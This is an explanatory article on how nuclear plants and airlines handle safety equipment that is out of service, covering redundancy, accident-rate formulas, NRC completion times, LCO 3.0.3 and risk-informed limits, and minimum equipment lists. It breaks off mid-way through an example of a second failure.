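# Graded responses when a safety function is out of service in high-risk systems

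## What does it mean for a safety function to be out of service?

Chemical plants, nuclear reactors, airliners and railways all carry equipment whose only purpose is to prevent accidents or limit their harm. Sometimes part of this equipment breaks, or technicians have to disconnect it for repair, while the system is still running. The operator can then shut the system down, keep it running without the protection (normally with a temporary substitute), or keep it running under restrictions such as lower power or speed. A graded response is a rule, fixed in advance, that bases this choice on how much protection is missing. Each industry has its own vocabulary, so the common ideas are easiest to explain with an invented plant.

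### A reactor with three safeguards

For example, a pump might slowly feed one liquid into a steel vessel to react with another. The reaction gives off heat, which cooling water in a jacket around the vessel carries away. If the cooling weakens or the feed runs too fast, the mixture warms, reacts faster and warms further, and the pressure climbs until the vessel bursts. Three safeguards can prevent this. At 6 bar an alarm sounds, and an operator should turn down the feed. At 8 bar a high-pressure trip, which consists of pressure sensors, a logic unit and a valve, automatically cuts off the feed, and the reaction dies away for lack of fresh material. At 10 bar a relief valve, held shut only by a spring, opens and releases the contents into a catch tank.

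The safety function here is to keep the pressure below what the vessel can withstand. The alarm with its operator, the trip and the relief valve are safeguards that perform this function. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, counts the operator as part of the safety system wherever the function depends on the operator's actions. It also counts the electricity and compressed air that the equipment needs.

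A demand is an event that requires a safeguard to act. HSE's *Relief systems / vent systems* lists operating errors, the loss of a supply such as cooling water, and a fire outside the vessel among the causes of overpressure. A safeguard may work against some demands but not others. A fire heats the vessel whether or not the feed is running, so a trip that stops the feed does not help, and only the relief valve protects the vessel.

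A safeguard is out of service when it cannot perform its function as specified. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adds in its 2022 safety glossary that an item has failed as soon as it becomes incapable of working, even if it isn't needed at that moment. Graded responses are for cases where one safeguard is lost but the function survives in a weaker form than the designers intended. For example, the reactor still has its alarm and relief valve when its trip fails.

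Designers create the middle ground on purpose, partly through redundancy, which means more equipment than the task needs. Suppose the trip has three pressure sensors and acts when any two of them read high. The trip still works if one sensor fails, and a false high reading from one sensor doesn't stop the reactor. Defence in depth is the wider arrangement, in which a different safeguard takes over when the one before it fails. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2005) sets out five levels of it for reactors, from preventing abnormal operation to emergency response outside the site, and treats the independence of the levels as crucial.

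Safeguards are hard to make independent. If one technician calibrates all three sensors wrongly, or the same residue plugs all three, the redundancy gives no protection. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards, or several parts of one safeguard, that designers had assumed to be independent. To find out how often this happens, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*. Of 112 hidden dangerous failures in process transmitters (the sensors that measure pressure, level, temperature and flow), 32 belonged to common-cause events. They proposed that reliability analysts set the common-cause share of such failures at 15 per cent, up from 6 per cent in an earlier data handbook. The installations differed widely, and some had no common-cause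 events for certain kinds of equipment, so the 15 per cent average may fit no particular plant.

Shared failures still greatly increase the chance of losing both sensors when either one would be enough. If each sensor is not working one per cent of the time and they fail independently, both are not working about 0.01 per cent of the time. If 15 per cent of failures disable both, the figure is about 0.15 per cent, fifteen times as much. One defence is diversity, which means using equipment with different attributes for the same task. The relief valve needs no electricity, so it still works during a power cut that disables the alarm.

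### Failed, under maintenance, degraded, unnoticed

A safeguard can be out of service in ways that look different from the control room. The most obvious is a fault the system detects, such as when a pressure sensor sends a signal outside its possible range and the logic unit turns on a warning light. A safeguard can also be out of service for maintenance, even when the equipment works. If a technician overrides a trip for a few hours to test it, the trip would not act during that time, but everyone concerned knows when the outage began and why.

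A degraded safeguard still works, but less well. For example, one of the three sensors may be dead, leaving the trip without a spare, or the feed valve may take twenty seconds to close instead of five. Whether the slow valve counts as out of service depends on the specification. If the pressure can pass the danger point in fifteen seconds, a valve that takes twenty is as useless as one that never moves, even though a casual test would show it closing.

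A safety function can be out of service without anyone noticing. The feed valve is open in normal operation, so if it seizes open, the reactor behaves as it did before. SINTEF's *PDS method handbook 2010 edition* (2010), a guide to reliability calculation from a Norwegian research institute, lists three ways such failures are found: automatic self-tests (together with chance observation by staff), periodic manual tests, and real demands, which reveal the failure too late. Maintenance can also turn a known outage into a hidden one if a technician finishes the job but leaves the override on, or leaves shut the small valve that connects a sensor to the vessel.

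Engineers call an outage "revealed" if somebody knows about it and "unrevealed" if nobody does. Whether an outage is revealed can depend on what the designers chose to measure. HSE gives the example of a stirrer that helps cool a reaction. If the blades fall off, the shaft keeps turning, so a shaft-speed sensor will not show the fault, but a torque sensor will show it.

### The accident-rate formula

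How much an outage matters depends on two quantities, how often demands occur and how likely the safeguard is to fail when one does:

**accident rate = demand rate × probability of failure on demand**

Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, use this relation to work out how reliable a safeguard must be to meet a given tolerable accident rate. For example, using numbers from King's *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, a safeguard that faces one demand every ten years and fails on 2 per cent of demands lets through 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 events a year, or one every 500 years.

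Suppose pressure in the reactor reaches the alarm point once a year. HSE takes one failure in ten as typical for an operator who must respond correctly to an alarm, so the trip faces a demand once in ten years. If the trip fails on one demand in 50, the pressure gets past it once in 500 years. If the relief valve fails on one demand in a hundred, the vessel bursts once in 50,000 years. Multiplying these figures is valid only if the safeguards fail independently of one another and of the demand. A power cut that stops the cooling pump and blacks out the alarm panel creates a demand and disables a safeguard at the same time, so the true rate of bursts is higher.

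King's 2 per cent means that the trip is completely out of service for 2 per cent of the time on average and sound for the rest, not that it is always slightly unreliable. In King's example the trip suffers a dangerous hidden failure once in 25 years (0.04 a year), and technicians test it once a year. A failure is equally likely at any point between tests, so on average it stays hidden for six months. The probability of failure on demand is therefore the failure rate multiplied by half the test interval: 0.04 × ½ = 0.02. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains that this probability climbs between tests and falls back only when somebody finds the fault and repairs it.

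The ordinary reliability figure therefore includes unrevealed outages but not revealed ones. In *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, Lundteigen and Rausand add the two, together with a third term for failures that testing cannot find, such as a valve that closes in a test but lacks the force to close against full process pressure. For the invented trip, unrevealed outages average two per cent of the year, or about seven days. If the trip fails once in 25 years and repairs take three days, revealed outages add only about three hours a year on average. Monthly tests would reduce the seven days to about fifteen hours, though Lundteigen and colleagues warn that very frequent testing wears the equipment and can make it less reliable.

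The formula overestimates accidents when demands are frequent. King shows this with 100 demands a year on the same trip. The multiplication gives two accidents a year, which is impossibly high for a trip that breaks only once in 25 years. He instead uses λ × (1 − e^(−DT/2)), where λ is the failure rate, D is the demand rate and T is the test interval. This agrees with the simple product when demands are rare and approaches the failure rate when they are common. The accident rate cannot exceed the failure rate because the trip works until it breaks. That limit does not apply if an operator keeps the plant running on a dead trip. At 100 demands a year, about two will occur during a one-week outage, and the trip will respond to neither.

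### What the three responses change

Suppose a self-test finds that the trip no longer works. Its probability of failure on demand rises from 0.02 to 1, so the estimated rate of vessel bursts rises fifty-fold. The table shows this calculation for the reactor and the effect of each response. All the figures are invented or borrowed for illustration, and each rate applies only while the condition lasts.

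| Condition | Demands per year | Alarm and operator fail | Trip or its substitute fails | Relief valve fails | Vessel bursts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | once in 50,000 years |
| Trip dead, nothing done | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | once in 1,000 years |
| Trip bypassed, second operator on watch | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | once in 10,000 years |
| Trip dead, feed rate cut | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | once in 5,000 years |
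| Reactor stopped and emptied | 0 | – | – | – | none while stopped |

Shutdown reduces the demand rate to zero. An empty vessel cannot overheat, so the missing trip no longer matters. The zero in the table excludes the process of stopping, which can itself create demands and in some systems is the most dangerous part.

Bypass with compensating measures replaces the disabled trip with another safeguard to reduce the probability of failure on demand. Here, a second person watches the pressure and closes the feed by hand at 8 bar. The extra factor of 0.1 in the table depends on that person being independent of the first operator. Most of that improvement is lost if the operator who missed the alarm is also the substitute for the trip, or if both people read the same faulty gauge.

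A bypass can also be partial. When one of three sensors fails, the logic unit can drop it from the vote. Both remaining sensors must then read high before the trip acts, so a failure of either one can disable the trip. The logic unit can instead count the failed sensor as a high reading, so that only one more high reading is needed. This keeps the protection strong but causes more needless stops.

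Restricted operation mainly lowers the demand rate. At a lower feed rate the reactor produces less heat, so the assumed frequency of dangerous pressure rises in the table falls from once a year to once every five years. Pressure also rises more slowly, which gives the operator more time to respond and should improve on the 0.1 for the alarm. If the vessel does burst, it contains less unreacted material. The formula leaves out this last benefit because it measures how often accidents happen, not how much harm each one does.

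Because all these figures are yearly rates, the risk that an outage adds depends on how long it lasts, which is why rules on outages usually set time limits. But every response, and any time limit, can start only once somebody knows that the trip isn't working. During an unrevealed outage, the reactor runs at full feed with nobody on watch, as in the table's second row, and no time limit has started. Even a well-designed scheme of graded responses therefore does nothing during the seven days a year when the trip isn't working and everyone believes it is.

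### Fail-open, fail-closed and fail-safe

Sometimes there is no time for anyone to choose a response, so the design has to settle in advance what happens when a safety function fails. An electric door lock, for example, can fail open or fail closed. It fails open if current holds the bolt in place, because a power cut releases the bolt. It fails closed if current is needed to draw the bolt back, because the door stays locked without power. The same terms apply to any check that must approve an action. When the check returns no result, a fail-open design lets the action proceed and a fail-closed design blocks it.

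Whether it is safer to fail open or fail closed depends on the system. A lock on a medicine store should fail closed, but a lock on a fire exit should fail open. Valve engineers use the same words for the valve's position, which can cause confusion. Lundteigen and colleagues describe a gas system in which an emergency valve opens on failure, which is the protective direction because it relieves the pressure.

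A fail-safe safeguard moves to its protective position when it loses its signal or power. The reactor's feed valve can be fail-safe if compressed air holds it open against a spring. If the air supply fails, the spring shuts the valve. The drawback is an occasional unnecessary stop. SINTEF's handbook classes failures that can cause such stops as "safe" failures, which assumes that stopping does no harm.

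For the reactor as described, that is roughly true, since the reaction dies away once the feed stops. It is false if the operators load all the ingredients at the start, as in many batch processes. Closing the feed valve then achieves nothing, because everything that can react is already inside, and only continued cooling, or injecting a chemical that stops the reaction, will prevent a runaway. HSE separates passive protective actions, such as cutting off a supply, from active ones that somebody or something must keep up. Active protection depends heavily on power, water and other supplies, so it is especially exposed to common-cause failure. A spring cannot make this reactor safe when the power fails, because there is no safe resting position for it to return to. A few hours later, when the reaction has finished and the contents are cool, the same vessel can lose all its power without danger.

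## What do nuclear and aviation rules require when a safeguard is lost?

Nuclear power and aviation write their graded responses in much the same form. Before anything breaks, the operator and its regulator agree on what may be out of service, for how long and on what terms. The two industries differ in what happens when they stop operating. An airliner with a broken safeguard can stay at the gate until it is repaired, but a nuclear power reactor has no equally harmless state because its fuel keeps producing heat long after the chain reaction stops.

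### Limiting conditions and completion times

Each US power reactor runs under a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that includes a set of rules called technical specifications. The regulation governing these rules, *Technical specifications* in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), centres on the limiting condition for operation, or LCO. An LCO sets the lowest capability or performance of equipment that safe operation requires. A reactor needs one for instruments that detect damage to the boundary holding the coolant, the starting conditions that accident analyses assume, the equipment those analyses rely on, and anything else that experience or risk assessment shows to be significant for public safety. When a plant does not meet an LCO, the company must shut the reactor down or take a remedial action that the technical specifications permit.

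The *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, an NRC training text, explains the three-column table that lists the remedial actions. A condition is one way of failing to meet the LCO, such as having one of two pumps inoperable. The required action is what the operators must then do, and the completion time is the deadline. When the action is a repair, the completion time is the allowed outage time. If the operators miss the deadline, another row of the table normally requires a shutdown, with its own deadlines.

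Limiting conditions for operation (LCOs) generally cover every redundant component, so that a plant can still handle an accident after any single failure. This is no longer assured while one component is out of service, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires action within a specified time whenever redundancy is lost, whether through a breakdown or planned maintenance.

The first step is to decide whether a faulty item still counts as operable. Under the NRC's *Operability Guidance*, the plant assesses the supporting systems as well as the item. An undamaged pump that has lost its cooling water or electricity may therefore be inoperable.

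### A diesel generator fails its test

If the grid fails, emergency diesel generators power the pumps that cool the reactor. Entry 3.8.1 of the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants*, the template for one common family of reactors, requires four sources of alternating current while the reactor is at power, two of them circuits from the grid and two of them diesel generators. Individual plants' rules differ from the template in detail, and some allow a diesel generator to be out of service for much longer than the template's 72 hours.

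Suppose that at 08:00 on Monday one generator fails to start in its monthly test. The completion times run from this discovery. The operators must check by 09:00 that both grid circuits are available, and repeat the check every eight hours.

Operators must also check for other outages that make the generator's failure more dangerous. The failed generator was the backup power supply for pump A, one of two emergency cooling pumps. If pump B is already out of service for maintenance, a grid failure would leave the plant with neither pump. The operators then have four hours to restore either the generator or pump B. After that, they must treat pump A as inoperable too, even though it still runs on grid power. With both pumps inoperable, a much stricter rule applies than the one for a single generator.

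By 08:00 on Tuesday, the operators must either show that the fault cannot also affect the other generator or start that generator to prove it works. This guards against a common-cause failure, such as bad fuel in both engines.

The repair is due by 08:00 on Thursday. If the mechanics finish on Wednesday and the generator passes its test, the entry no longer applies and the plant keeps running. If they do not finish in time, the reactor must be in hot standby (no chain reaction, but the coolant still hot and under pressure) by 14:00 on Thursday. The traditional form of the entry also requires cold shutdown, with the coolant below 93°C, by 20:00 on Friday.

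The entry shortens the deadline as more sources fail:

| Power sources out of service | Time allowed for restoring a source |
|---|---|
| One diesel generator | 72 hours |
| One grid circuit | 72 hours |
| Both grid circuits | 24 hours |
| One grid circuit and one diesel generator | 12 hours |
| Both diesel generators | 2 hours |
| Three or more sources | None: the default shutdown rule applies |

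The two-hour limit is very short, but it still gives operators some time before they must shut down the reactor. With both generators out of service, the grid is the plant's only source of alternating current, and shutting down would disturb that supply by removing a large power station from the grid.

A growing number of plants are also allowed to calculate a longer completion time, up to 30 days, based on the risk of their actual configuration. The owner of Davis-Besse in Ohio applied to the NRC for this option in July 2026 (Craven, 2026, *License Amendment Request to Revise Technical Specifications*).

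### LCO 3.0.3, the default shutdown

No table can list every combination of failures, so LCO 3.0.3 applies when no entry fits the situation. It also applies when operators have missed a required action and the entry gives no further steps, or when an entry refers them to the rule. Mann (2021), in *Draft Traveler for NRC Feedback*, reproduces the rule's long-standing text and lists the entries that lead to it, including those for the loss of three or more power sources, all required coolant leak monitors, or so much emergency cooling that less than one full train of pumps remains.

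Another is the loss of two or more accumulators, tanks of water under gas pressure that empty into the reactor if a large pipe breaks. Suppose the operators of a pressurised-water reactor find two of them inoperable at noon on Monday. They must begin the shutdown by 13:00 and reach hot standby by 19:00 (seven hours after discovery), hot shutdown by 01:00 on Tuesday (13 hours) and cold shutdown by 01:00 on Wednesday (37 hours). All the times count from noon, so operators who reach hot standby early have more time for the next step. If technicians restore the tanks during the shutdown, the operators may stop it and return to power.

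Boiling-water reactors follow a similar sequence. Theirs used to include an intermediate step, reaching startup mode within about seven hours, but in December 2024 the NRC approved an industry proposal to remove it (Mehta, 2024, *Final Safety Evaluation of Technical Specifications Task Force Traveler TSTF-597*).

The original rule required pressurised-water reactors to be in hot standby within one hour. In 1980 the NRC changed this to give operators one hour to prepare and six more to reach hot standby, partly so that they could warn grid controllers that the station was about to stop supplying power.

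LCO 3.0.3 applies regardless of how important the missing equipment is. A plant that has lost all its leak monitors faces the same deadlines as one that has lost most of its emergency cooling. This helps crews facing an unforeseen failure, because they do not have to assess its importance under pressure before knowing what to do. But it also means some reactors shut down over faults that pose little danger.

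### The airline minimum equipment list

An airline's minimum equipment list names the equipment that may be broken when an aircraft takes off, whereas a reactor's technical specifications list what must work. Under section 121.628 of the US aviation regulations, an airliner may not take off with any installed instrument or equipment inoperable unless the airline has an approved list and follows its conditions. Any item that affects airworthiness must work if the list does not mention it.

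The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes a master list of equipment that each type of aircraft may fly without, drawn up with the manufacturer's help. Each airline then writes its own list, which can be stricter than the master list but not looser. The regulation excludes equipment that the aircraft's certification requires and that is essential for safe flight in all operating conditions. It also excludes equipment that an airworthiness directive (a mandatory safety order) requires to be working, unless the directive makes an exception.

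Each item on the list has a repair category. Category B allows three days, category C ten and category D 120. Category A has no standard interval, so each item's entry gives the limit, such as a number of flights. The day the crew or mechanics record the fault does not count. For example, if a pilot logs a category B fault on Monday, mechanics must fix it by the end of Thursday.

An entry may include conditions as well as a deadline. The letter M marks a maintenance procedure that mechanics normally carry out before the flight, such as disconnecting the faulty unit or locking a valve in a safe position. The letter O marks an operating procedure for the crew or the flight planners, such as flying at a lower altitude or carrying extra fuel. Mechanics normally also put a placard in the cockpit so the next crew knows the item does not work.

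The minimum equipment list governs whether an aircraft may take off with failed equipment. If something fails in the air, the pilots follow the emergency and abnormal procedures in their manuals and consult the list only before the next departure. The captain may refuse the aircraft even if the list permits the flight.

The entries mostly cover faults one at a time, so before dispatching an aircraft with several listed faults, the airline must consider whether they interact or together overload the crew. The list also does not help mechanics find the cause of a fault. Before the Spanair accident at Madrid in 2008, mechanics used it to dispatch an aircraft whose minor fault may have been a symptom of a more serious one.

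### Flying without collision avoidance

Large airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, usually TCAS II, that detects nearby aircraft by exchanging radio signals with their transponders. It alerts the pilots to traffic and, if a collision threatens, issues an instruction to climb or descend. It backs up air traffic control and the pilots' lookout as a last safeguard.

Suppose the system fails its self-test on Monday morning. The FAA usually lists it as category B, so the airliner may fly until midnight on Thursday if two conditions are met. Mechanics must deactivate and secure the system so that a half-working unit can't give false commands, and no procedure on the route or approach may require it. The airline's own operating procedure might add a note to the flight planners and a reminder to the crew to listen more closely for other traffic on the radio.

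The rules are less strict for smaller losses. If only one pilot's display of the avoidance commands fails, the usual entry allows ten days for repair, as long as the pilot flying the aircraft has a working display and working audio.

None of this replaces the lost protection, because a pilot looking out of the window at night or in cloud cannot do what the system does. The case for allowing the flight is that air traffic control remains at full strength, the last safeguard rarely has to act, and the permitted period is only three days. Some protection also remains as long as the airliner's transponder works, because other aircraft can still detect it with their own collision-avoidance systems and steer away. A failed transponder is more serious because it weakens several safeguards that appear separate. It disables the airliner's own system, hides the airliner from other aircraft's systems,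 and deprives controllers of much of their radar information.

### Why a reactor needs a different rule

Both schemes also default to stopping operation when a fault isn't covered. An aircraft with a fault that its list doesn't cover stays on the ground, and a reactor with a fault that no entry covers falls under LCO 3.0.3. In both industries, anyone who wants to continue must find written permission that was drafted without the pressure of a late flight or a power contract.

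However, the default is far less risky in aviation. An aircraft at the gate is already in its safest state, where a missing collision-avoidance system does not matter. Refusing takeoff costs money and annoys passengers but creates hardly any danger. A large reactor that produces 3,400 megawatts of heat at full power, by contrast, still produces roughly 200 megawatts just after shutdown and around 15 a day later. Pumps have to carry that heat away, and they need electricity. A plant that shuts down because a diesel generator failed still needs diesel generators afterwards, so the technical specifications contain a separate entry on power sources during shutdown.

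Another difference is the process of shutting down. Mann describes a shutdown from full power as a major operation that uses a range of equipment and procedures, whereas most of the equipment in the technical specifications is on standby and is not used in steady operation. He finds that only one of the conditions that lead to LCO 3.0.3, the loss of electrical distribution, affects normal operation. Whether shutting down is riskier than staying at power depends on the fault and has to be calculated.

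Aircraft also return to their safest state several times a day, so airlines can check the list before each departure. Many reactors run continuously between refuellings, so the completion time has to set the point at which operators decide whether to keep running.

An aircraft in flight is much more like a reactor because it cannot simply stop, and an emergency landing has its own risks. This is why the pilots' procedures replace the minimum equipment list once the aircraft is airborne.

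### Who may depart from the rule

Both industries allow the people on the spot to depart from the rules in an emergency. Section 50.54(x) of the nuclear regulations lets a plant depart from its licence when public safety needs immediate action and there is no obvious permitted action that would protect people as well. At a minimum, a licensed senior operator must approve the departure. Section 91.3 of the aviation regulations lets a captain deviate from any flight rule as far as an in-flight emergency requires.

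Most requests for relief involve minor delays, such as a spare part that is a day late or a repair that needs 80 hours when the rule allows 72. A nuclear plant can then ask for a notice of enforcement discretion, in which the NRC agrees not to enforce a particular requirement for a short period. According to NRC guidance quoted by Mann, full power and cold shutdown are the two safest states, and moving between them may increase risk. Discretion is for cases in which obeying the rule would force the plant to change state "without a corresponding health and safety benefit".

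Airlines can extend a repair deadline more quickly. A US carrier with the right authorization can extend a category B or C repair interval itself, as long as it tells the FAA within 24 hours. It cannot extend category A or D intervals. European rules allow one extension for categories B, C and D, no longer than the original interval, and only when events outside the airline's control prevented the repair. If the list does not permit a flight with passengers, an airline may ask the FAA for a special flight permit to fly the empty aircraft somewhere it can be repaired.

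Granting exceptions whenever a deadline is inconvenient can weaken it and leave little pressure to repair the equipment. If managers expect an extension, they can order parts late, plan a 90-hour repair despite a 72-hour limit and leave the regulator to choose between granting more time and forcing a costly shutdown. The company also profits from an extension and supplies most of the facts about the fault.

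A rigid deadline can force a harmful action, and US law allows for this at one kind of plant. If a plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel exceeds a safety limit, the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) requires corrective action or a shutdown "unless this action would further reduce the margin of safety". The parallel rule for reactors has no such exception. A reactor that exceeds a safety limit must shut down, and it may not restart until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) authorizes it.

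This reply is much stronger for reactors than for airlines. A reactor that misses its deadline by eight hours may avoid a risky change of state, whereas an airline that gets three more days to fly with a broken collision-avoidance system mainly avoids a cancelled flight. Yet the airline gets its exception more easily. This is defensible because the list already excludes the most essential equipment, so a few more days without a listed item should add little risk. The European conditions also address the worry about planning for extensions better than the American ones, because they tie extensions to events the airline could not control.

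Enforcement discretion is little help to reactors under LCO 3.0.3, because a plant can hardly prepare a request and get an answer within an hour. The industry has therefore tried to write the exceptions into the rule. Its Technical Specifications Task Force drafts standard changes, called travelers. According to the NRC's *NRR Office Instruction LIC-600*, an approved traveler goes into a future edition of the template, and plants can apply to adopt the change.

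An early traveler for reactors of the Combustion Engineering design allowed 24 hours for repair, instead of requiring an immediate shutdown, when both trains of certain systems fail, including the control room's emergency air cleaning. For a set of relief valves, it allowed eight hours. The NRC's *Model Safety Evaluation for Plant-Specific Adoption of Technical Specifications Task Force Traveler* accepts the change on conditions that address much of the objection. The extra time is available only when staff discover the double failure, and never when they deliberately disable the second train. For several of the systems, operators must also verify that a backup works or that the coolant's radioactivity is within limits.

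The NRC's case for that change depends on its finding that the added risk is small. The agency also argues that waiting 24 hours makes the consequences of an accident no worse, because an accident during the old six-hour shutdown could already have exceeded the radiation dose limits. This argument doesn't justify the change on its own, because the longer the plant runs without the system, the more likely an accident is to happen in that time.

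Mann's 2021 draft, TSTF-585, went further. It would have given every type of plant 24 hours before starting an LCO 3.0.3 shutdown if the failure was unplanned and the plant assessed and managed the risk. In ten years of reports, covering about 1,000 reactor-years, he counted 52 immediate shutdowns required by the technical specifications, or one per reactor every 19 years. Only about half of the shutdowns that crews began under LCO 3.0.3 ended with the reactor shut down. Mann takes this as a sign that more time would often avoid the disturbance. But the figure also shows that the existing rule already lets crews stop a shutdown after a quick repair, and it doesn't show how many of the remaining faults they could have repaired within a day. Mann was also arguing on behalf of an industry that loses revenue whenever a reactor stops.

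By late 2024 the proposal had changed to a standard delay of six hours, with 24 hours allowed only if a risk assessment gave an acceptable result. Honcharik (2024), in *Summary of November 13, 2024, Public Meeting with the TSTF*, records that the task force planned to accept an added chance of core damage of up to one in 100,000 per event, ten times the figure in earlier versions, if the plant took measures to manage the risk. NRC staff also asked for a limit on the momentary risk. Without one, a brief outage could be extremely dangerous while it lasted and still pass the test. An added chance of one in 100,000 over a single day, for example, corresponds to a rate of about one damaged core every 270 years. The staff also wanted a written record of each decision and a justification for making even the six-hour delay standard.

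The NRC appears to have approved the proposal. Westinghouse's *LSC Product Catalog* lists it as "TSTF-585-A, Revision 5", and the industry uses the letter A for travelers that the NRC has approved. In May 2026 the NRC released a Missouri plant's application to adopt it, *Callaway Plant Unit 1, Application to Revise Technical Specifications to Adopt TSTF-585* (2026). A traveler does not change any plant's licence by itself, so a plant keeps its one-hour limit until the NRC amends that plant's technical specifications.

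## How long may operation continue without the safeguard?

Deadlines such as the 72 hours allowed for a broken diesel generator rest largely on judgement. The people who set them drew on operating experience, risk studies and engineering judgement, according to NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, a template for reviewing plants' applications. A plant can also calculate its deadline by estimating how much risk the outage adds each day. It must shut down if the total reaches a limit before the repair is done.

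### The risk of one outage

US reactor owners estimate this risk with a probabilistic risk assessment, a computer model of what could go wrong at the plant. The model starts from events such as a grid failure, a burst pipe or a fire, each with an estimated frequency, and finds the combinations of further failures that would damage the fuel. The frequencies of these combinations add up to the core damage frequency. To find the frequency while a component is out of service, analysts mark it as failed and run the model again. They must also remove any assumption that staff will repair it during an accident.

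Over a short period, the chance of an accident is roughly its frequency multiplied by the length of the period. (The exact expression is 1 − e^(−FT), but the difference is negligible for numbers this small.) If the normal frequency is F₀, a plant runs a risk of F₀ × T during a period T even when nothing unusual is out of service. If the frequency rises to F₁ during an outage, the risk over the same period is F₁ × T. The outage accounts only for the difference:

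**added risk of one outage = (F₁ − F₀) × T**

The NRC calls the core damage probability added by an outage the incremental conditional core damage probability. Suppose a reactor's normal core damage frequency is 2×10⁻⁵ a year, or once in 50,000 years, and losing one train of a cooling system raises it to 2×10⁻⁴. Each day of the outage adds 1.8×10⁻⁴ ÷ 365, or about one chance in two million, of core damage. If the plant may add at most 10⁻⁵, the outage can last 10⁻⁵ ÷ 1.8×10⁻⁴ = 0.056 years, or about 20 days. In normal operation, the reactor accumulates the same risk in six months.

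The normal frequency F₀ accounts for the average time that other equipment spends out of service, because some pump or valve is usually under repair.

### What the NRC accepts as small

Plant operators can support a request for a longer completion time with this calculation. NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2011), known as Regulatory Guide 1.177, gives limits for the added chance of core damage and limits ten times stricter for a large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby can take protective action. Both sets of limits apply. The last column of the table applies the core damage limit to the example.

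| Request | Added chance of core damage per outage | Added chance of a large early release per outage | Time allowed in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent change to a completion time | Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ | 2 days |
| One-time extension | Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ | 2 days |
| One-time extension with effective compensating measures | Below 10⁻⁵ | Below 10⁻⁶ | 20 days |

These figures come from the 2011 edition. The NRC released a newer one, *Regulatory Guide 1.177, Revision 2*, in January 2021. Plants do not have to follow either edition and may justify a request by other methods.

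The NRC chose the 2011 limits to match those in an existing industry guide on maintenance, so they do not rest on a separate argument that one in a million is the right amount of risk. The agency describes the limits as approximate, so it could approve a request with a result of 1.1×10⁻⁶ or refuse one with a result of 0.9×10⁻⁶.

### One outage and a year of outages

Technical specifications do not usually limit how often a plant may use the same completion time. If a plant has twelve outages in a year and each adds just under 10⁻⁶, every one of them passes the test in the table. Together they add almost 1.2×10⁻⁵, which is more than half of the example plant's normal yearly risk. The NRC therefore also looks at the yearly total when a plant asks for a permanent change:

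**added risk per year = outages per year × average length × (F₁ − F₀)**

A companion document, Regulatory Guide 1.174, sets the limits for this total. An increase in core damage frequency of less than 10⁻⁶ a year is normally acceptable, and an increase of up to 10⁻⁵ a year is allowed if the plant's overall core damage frequency is below 10⁻⁴ a year.

A request can pass the yearly test but fail the test for a single outage. Suppose the example plant wants to extend a completion time from 3 days to 14. It has one such outage a year, and repairs take a day on average. Nobody knows how long repairs will take with the longer completion time, so the NRC suggests assuming that the average grows in proportion, here to 4.7 days. The yearly risk then rises by about 1.8×10⁻⁶, which can be acceptable under the companion guide. But the test for a single outage assumes that the repair takes all 14 days,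 which would add 6.9×10⁻⁶, almost seven times that test's limit.

The number of outages per year must include planned maintenance as well as breakdowns. According to the NRC, workers may take a component out of service three to ten times as often as it fails, so a calculation based only on failures could miss most of the risk.

The yearly test can miss a short period of great danger because it averages risk over the year, and the test for each outage doesn't limit how many outages a plant has. When NRC inspectors judge mistakes in how a plant managed maintenance risk, they use the probability added by the outage rather than the change in yearly frequency.

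### A limit calculated for the plant's actual condition

A fixed completion time stays the same even when several other components are under repair. NEI 06-09, a guideline from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US nuclear industry's trade body, replaces the fixed time with one that depends on the plant's condition. The NRC accepted the guideline in 2007. A traveler called TSTF-505 provides the wording that plants use to add the method to their technical specifications.

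Suppose the cooling train in the example fails on 1 March, and its ordinary completion time is seven days. The programme keeps this deadline of 8 March, but if the repair will take longer, the plant can use a risk-informed completion time, which it calculates from all the equipment out of service at that moment. With a limit of 10⁻⁵, this is again 20 days. The period starts when the train fails, so the plant has until 21 March.

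The plant must take risk management actions well before then, when the added risk reaches a tenth of the limit, which takes about two days here. It might postpone other risky work, move a planned test to another week or put more mechanics on the repair. NRC staff pointed out that a draft of the guideline did not require these actions until a plant reached the threshold, which would be three days into a 30-day outage. Under the version that the NRC accepted, a plant that expects planned maintenance to cross the threshold must take the actions at the earliest appropriate time.

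The allowed time is capped at 30 days, even if the formula gives a longer time. If losing a component raised the example plant's core damage frequency from 2×10⁻⁵ to 3×10⁻⁵ a year, the formula alone would allow the component to be out of service for a year. The cap overrides the formula whenever the increase is less than about 1.2×10⁻⁴ a year. Under NEI 06-09, operators also may not deliberately enter a condition in which the core damage frequency reaches 10⁻³ a year, however briefly.

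A plant is not allowed to use a calculated time if the system can no longer perform its safety function. If one of two trains is lost, the other can still perform the function as long as nothing else fails, but if both are lost, the ordinary rule for that condition applies regardless of the calculated risk. For example, a plant that has lost both of its grid circuits may qualify for more than the usual 24 hours, but only if its diesel generators can supply the safety equipment on their own.

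If the calculated time runs out, the usual shutdown deadlines apply.

### When something else fails

Suppose a second component fails on 11 March, ten days into the outage, and the core damage frequency rises to 8×10⁻⁴. The second failure alone might have raised it only to 5×10⁻⁵. The combination is far worse because each component can partly make up for the loss of the other, so the plant has to run the model with both missing rather than add up their separate effects.

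The increase over the normal frequency is now 7.8×10⁻⁴ a year. A calculation that starts from zero now, with a limit of 10⁻⁵, gives 4.7 days. But the plant already used 4.9×10⁻⁶, almost half of its limit, in the first ten days, so the time left depends on whether the calculation counts those days.

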